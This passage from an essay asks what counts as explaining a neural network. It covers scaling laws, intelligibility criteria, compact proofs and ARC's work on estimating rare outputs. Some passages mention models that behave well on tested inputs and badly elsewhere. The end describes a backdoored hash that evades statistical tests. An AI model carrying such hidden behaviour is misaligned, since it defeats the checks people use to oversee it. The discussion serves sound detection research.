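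The reply shows that a fitted formula can be the beginning of an explanation. It doesn't show that this one is, because Bode's Law also began as a fit to the planets' distances from the Sun, and it gave the wrong distance for Neptune. Scaling laws are therefore worth comparing with both fitted formulas that led to explanations and those that didn't.

Scaling laws are much less flexible than epicycles. With enough circles, an astronomer can reproduce almost any repeating path, so a good fit proves little. A scaling law has only three adjustable numbers, *E*, *a* and *b*, and it would fail if a larger run had a higher loss or if the improvements stopped shrinking. But scaling laws apply much less widely than Balmer's formula for hydrogen lines. Physicists found other series of hydrogen lines that fitted an extended version of his formula with the same constant, while engineers have to find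 new values of *E*, *a* and *b* whenever they change the training recipe.

The comparison with Ptolemy also overlooks that engineers can choose how much computation to use, whereas astronomers could not move the planets. The points on a fixed-recipe curve come from experiments in which engineers varied the computation and measured the loss. When two models share a recipe, one may have a lower loss because it trained for longer, and the formula can be used to calculate what its loss would have been otherwise. On Woodward's account that is an explanation, though a shallow one. The trend against calendar date is not, because changing the date would not itself lower a model's loss.

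### An argument from neuroscience

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that pursuing better predictions can leave scientists with less understanding. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021), she discusses research that uses neural networks to model brains, whereas interpretability researchers study the networks themselves.

One of her cases concerns the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Engineers want to turn recordings from it into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. An older type of model gives each brain cell a preferred direction and assumes that

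firing rate = baseline + *k* × cos(angle between the movement and the preferred direction)

A cell with a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a *k* of 10 would fire 30 times per second for a movement in its preferred direction, and 25 times per second for a movement 60 degrees away from it. This model is easy to understand but too simple. Artificial neural networks decode the recordings more accurately, but a scientist who uses one no longer has a plain statement of what the cells are doing. Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in models of the visual system and concludes that accuracy trades off against understanding.

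Her explanation is that a model can provide understanding without being strictly true. Scientists can learn from the cosine formula because it leaves so much out. A network that puts the missing details back predicts better, but those details make it hard to reason with.

Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that there is no fundamental trade-off. They accept that deep networks are difficult to understand, but argue that scientists can still use them, alongside older methods, to learn about the brain. Suppose a network trained to recognise objects predicts recordings from the visual cortex better than an identical network trained on another task. That is evidence about what the cortex is for, and scientists can use it without understanding how either network works. Sullivan made a similar point about medicine and climate science.

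Crook and Kästner seem right that the trade-off between accuracy and understanding isn't a law. In Chirimuuta's cases, the most accurate models available were harder to understand than their predecessors, but a later model could be both accurate and simple, as Newton's was. A scientist who has to pick a model today still faces the choice she describes.

The trade-off between clarity and accuracy applies less directly when the network itself is the subject. A scaling law is about as simple as a model can be and also very accurate, so using one doesn't sacrifice clarity for accuracy. But it doesn't explain how a network does particular tasks, and making it more complicated would not add that explanation. The trade-off appears more clearly in Friedman's experiments, where simplified copies of networks were easier to study but often matched the originals less well on new inputs.

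## Must a person be able to follow the explanation?

If you heat a gas in a sealed container, its pressure rises. If you think of the gas as moving molecules, you can see why without calculating anything. Heat makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often. The philosopher Henk de Regt uses cases like this to illustrate a criterion he developed with the physicist Dennis Dieks. They propose that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations.

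Under this criterion, understanding requires a modest kind of prediction. A person has to be able to tell that the pressure will rise, but not by how much. Physicists who can't forecast a double pendulum can still meet the criterion. Someone can also meet it by knowing that *q* always grows twice as fast as *p* in percentage terms in the two-input network from the section on reformulation. That person can see at once that *q* will end up larger if the two start equal and training has to raise the output. The path kernel gives the exact answer for the same network, but nobody can use it to tell anything about the result in advance.

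De Regt also thinks that intelligibility depends on both the theory and people's skills and habits. Many of Newton's contemporaries found it absurd that gravity could act across empty space, but later physicists grew used to it. Likewise, a description of a network that baffles everyone today might make sense to researchers after years of working with such descriptions.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton described a stricter requirement, which he called simulatability. A person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. A person could do this for the two-parameter network. A language model with eight billion parameters does about 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so a person who did one per second without sleeping would need about 500 years. Lipton pointed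 out that simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, so a small neural network can be easier to work through than a huge decision tree.

Simulatability helps someone check a calculation for mistakes, but it is a poor test of understanding. A clerk could work through a small network by hand, get every output right and never notice a pattern. People also understand gases quite well, though nobody can follow every molecule in one. De Regt's criterion seems closer to what people want when they ask for an explanation they can follow.

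### Measuring an explanation by the work it saves

De Regt and Lipton both start from what a person can do. Another approach is to ask how much computation an explanation saves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers, each of which had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

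A computer can run a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers and count the correct answers. This proves exactly how accurate the network is (99.92 per cent on average), but it takes about 140 trillion operations and doesn't explain how the network works.

The researchers then looked inside the networks and found that an attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. On average, the weight grows by a factor of 3.4 each time a number rises by 1. In the list 20, 20, 20, 21, the largest number therefore gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53 per cent, of the weight. The copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in one list in 7,000. A person who knows this can guess without calculating that mistakes are most likely when the largest numbers are close together or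 when all four are very small.

Gross and colleagues used this account to shorten the proof. Because of the way an attention head averages the numbers it attends to, a network that is right on certain simple lists must also be right on lists that mix them. For example, checking lists such as 50, 30, 30, 20 and 50, 12, 12, 20, which contain at most three different numbers, is enough to cover the list 50, 30, 12, 20. A still shorter proof uses the fact that numbers well below the largest get very little weight. For this proof, they assumed that the network always receives whichever of these numbers would do the most harm, so they didn't have to check each one separately.

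| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2<sup>47</sup> (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2<sup>30</sup> (about 1.1 billion) |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2<sup>14</sup> (about 16,000) |
| Use the whole account | 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2<sup>13</sup> (about 8,000) |

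The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the account behind the proof is correct. Gross and colleagues use this count to gauge how much remains to be understood.

A fuller account of the network therefore made the proof shorter, but it also weakened the guarantee, because the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the account leaves out. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared proofs of the same length. Some of these proofs treat the attention head as if it responded only to the size of the numbers, which is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others. The guarantees tended to be stronger for the networks where this simplification was more accurate. So among proofs of the same length, a more faithful account seems to give a better guarantee.

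A low guarantee doesn't always mean a poor explanation, as with the guarantees for networks that combine shuffles. When Gross and colleagues left out one mathematical trick for adding up errors, the guarantee from the shortest proof fell from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent, even though their explanation of the network hadn't changed.

The biggest obstacle is that small errors add up. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying several of a network's tables of numbers separately. Each simplification was nearly right, but a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst way, which made the guarantee worthless. If 10,000 numbers are each off by 1 in a random direction, their total will typically be off by about 100, but a proof that can't rule out all the errors going in the same direction has to allow for 10,000. The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason why errors in a network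 don't build up, and they suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees.

### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that studies AI safety mathematically and funded Gross's work, is trying to produce such estimates. People normally find a network's average behaviour by running it on random inputs. If the output has a variance of *V*, the average over *N* runs has a squared error of about

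*V* / *N*

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that a good explanation of a network should let a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as averaging *N* runs would, using no more computation than those runs. ARC conjectures that every network has such an explanation, and that it need not be much longer than the network's list of parameters.

Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of catastrophe. Estimating that chance by sampling catastrophic outputs directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but a few million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

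ARC wants the estimate to follow from the network's structure, not from an assumption that new inputs will resemble those already tried. Suppose an explanation gives no reason to expect anything but 0, and a program then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the output is nearly always 1. ARC's estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 but would still estimate an average of 0 for the rest. ARC thinks that if the network really does always output 1, there is a reason, and a good explanation would include it. The rule is meant for models that behave well on the inputs people test and badly elsewhere. ARC has not managed to define it exactly, according to one of its researchers in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026).

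An obvious way to cheat is to give the right answer as the "explanation". ARC therefore requires the estimator to do well on a question chosen at random from a large family of questions about the same network, much as a teacher might ask a student a new question instead of repeating one from the quiz. ARC's standard is thus a version of the predictive standard that also requires the predictions to take little compute and to come from the network's structure.

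### Outputs too rare to sample

Sampling is least useful for rare events. A fault that affects one input in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a million tests, but it will probably appear if a billion people use the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways of estimating such probabilities on language models with one, two and four layers.

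They made random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and looked at how often a model would choose a particular next token. By running each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, they found tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each method to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to usually see the token even once.

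Some of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that choice. Suppose a model gives the output only when the prompt contains a certain word, which happens once in a million prompts. If we put the word in half of our test prompts, half of them will produce the output. We then count each of those outputs as 0.000001 / 0.5, or 0.000002, so the average over all the test prompts is one in a million, which is the true rate.

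In another method, Wu and Hilton recorded the model's internal activity just before the output, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This turned about 65,000 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the rare output requires both parts to be unusually high, and each is high once in 10,000 inputs, we would probably never see it in the real records but would expect about 43 cases in the artificial ones.

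If *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate, each estimate received a penalty of

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

The penalty is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average penalties. The "best constant" is the best single guess for all the tokens. It represents ordinary sampling, which can't distinguish between the tokens.

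| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombining internal activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, treating input tokens separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, considering input tokens together | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, although it searches for examples and does not explain why the rare output occurs. Using more runs improved the recombining method only up to a point, which suggests that its main assumption was wrong. Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, if *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *x* and *x*² are uncorrelated, even though *x* determines *x*².

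*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no examples and so gives an estimate of zero, while assuming independence tends to make estimates too high. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For instance, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance can be broken into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance.

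### Random networks and tiny trained ones

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights on random inputs, without running any inputs through them.

The simplest case is one unit that computes max(0, *z*), where *z* follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas an estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. Each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input roughly follows a bell curve too. A program can therefore work out the averages and correlations in each layer from those in the layer before. To improve accuracy, it also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure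 how far the values depart from a bell curve.

For networks with 256 units in each layer, the best versions of this method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, though the theory implies that they would outperform it in wider networks. These comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations, but ARC's current program spends most of its running time on other steps, so it is not yet as fast as the figures suggest.

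The method did particularly well on rare events. In one test, it estimated the probability that a unit's input would rise above 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, its estimates were typically within 30 per cent of the truth when that probability was about one in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computation is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than one in 5,695.

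Random networks are an easy case because they lack the structure that training creates, which a bell curve doesn't describe. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because a partly trained network is no longer random. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify learned structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

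Even tiny networks are still hard to understand fully. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and ARC had tried and failed to understand one with 432. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* that August, Hilton (2026) said that matching sampling can be surprisingly hard even for networks of this size.

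This verdict is much harsher than most interpretability researchers would give. Many are satisfied with the trigonometric account of the modular addition network, which is far larger than anything in the collection. ARC also wants an explanation to cover every feature of a network that affects its average performance, including the untidy ones a person would leave out.

### Explanations that nobody can read

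ARC does not expect people to read the explanations it is looking for. An explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network, because only another program would read it. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that other researchers seek.

There is a case for calling it understanding. The program would derive its answers from the network's structure, not from a list of stored outputs. It could also calculate how the average would change if someone altered a weight, and Woodward thinks an explanation must answer questions of this kind. People who used the program might know far more about a network's dangerous behaviour than people who had read a clear but incomplete account of it.

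But by de Regt's criterion, nobody would find the explanation intelligible, since nobody could see any of its consequences without running the program. Saving space or computation doesn't make up for this. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original file and contains the same information, but people don't usually learn anything by looking at it. Similarly, in 1976 a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases to complete the proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians could be confident that the theorem was true, but many still wanted to know why.

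It seems better to say that such a network would have an explanation that no person understood. Its users would know that there was a reason for the estimate and that the program had taken it into account, but not what it was. That is enough for some purposes. A company that wants to know whether a model will cause a disaster more than once in a trillion uses should prefer a reliable estimate to a readable explanation, but an engineer who wants to design a better model, or who suspects that the company has defined "disaster" badly, needs an explanation they can follow.

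Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that the best explanation depends on what the person already knows and wants to do. They quote a maxim that we can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". The two kinds of explanation can also be combined. Gross's shortest proof uses a one-sentence description (attend to large numbers and copy them) together with about 8,000 quantities that are best handled by a computer. For larger networks, such a combination may be the most people can hope for.

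### Whether a short account has to exist

All of this assumes that there is an explanation to find. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, doubts that there usually is. He argues that some computations have no shortcut, a property he calls computational irreducibility, so the only way to learn their result is to carry out every step. If a trained network does a computation of this kind, nobody can replace it with a shorter account.

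Wolfram supports this with experiments on grids of black and white cells. Each row of a grid is computed from the row above, and each cell uses one of two simple rules. A program changes the rule for one cell at random, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats this many times. In one experiment, the program searched for a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps. It succeeded, but different runs found different solutions, and Wolfram could recognise no mechanism in most of them. A simple solution that used the second rule only once did exist, but the program usually didn't find it.

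Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results. We should therefore not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does, although shortcuts will exist in limited cases.

Wolfram's experiments are good evidence that trial and error can miss a simple solution, but weaker evidence that the solutions it finds have no explanation. Wolfram judged this largely from pictures of the grids, and networks that multiply modulo a prime also looked hopelessly complicated until researchers reordered the numbers. Random changes to a grid may also lead to different kinds of solution from gradient descent. The modular addition network shows that gradient descent sometimes finds a mechanism people can describe. Wolfram could call this one of his pockets of reducibility, but then the disagreement is about how large and common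 those pockets are, which researchers can settle only by looking for them.

Nguyen suggests, more cautiously, that there may be no "succinct or human-comprehensible description" of what a network does. Physicists and biologists can usually assign a question to one level, such as atoms or cells, but in deep learning it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, the way layers interact, the training data or the course of training. If there is no such description, the field might need standards of explanation that depend less on whether people can follow the result, such as the one ARC proposes.

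However, a short description can still be useless to a person. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the training program and the random numbers it used are enough to specify every weight in the finished network. This description is very short, but using it would mean repeating all the training. The full list of weights is much longer but much quicker to use. ARC hopes to find descriptions in between, longer than the training program but faster to run.

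A network may also have a short description that nobody can find. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that people can learn nothing from the scrambled code except what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, the original would still be a good account of it, but nobody could recover the original from the scrambled weights. This is one reason ARC wants to observe a network throughout training and record structure as it forms, instead of trying to work everything out at the end.

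The best reply to Wolfram is that a computation can have unpredictable details and a predictable average. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 zeros and ones. No one knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string, and the only known way to learn an input's output is to do the whole calculation. But the outputs behave like random strings, so a given string has a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>, and about half of all outputs end in a zero. A person can see this without calculating anything, so it meets de Regt's criterion. Something similar happened in Wolfram's experiments. He trained a grid to compute a function with two values, 0 and 1, and then gave it every possible input, including kinds it had never been trained on. The most common outcome was a blank result, followed by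 those two values.

Predictable averages don't help with every question. They don't explain why a chatbot gave a user a particular piece of bad advice, and if the computation behind that advice really is irreducible, there may be no better explanation than the computation itself. Averages can also mislead when someone has hidden an exception. Suppose a programmer changed SHA-256 so that one secret password always produced a string of zeros. Nearly every statistical test would give the same result as before, but if people used the password often, the estimate of that string's frequency would be too low by an enormous factor. To correct the estimate, someone would have to find the exception in the code, or find a program that could.
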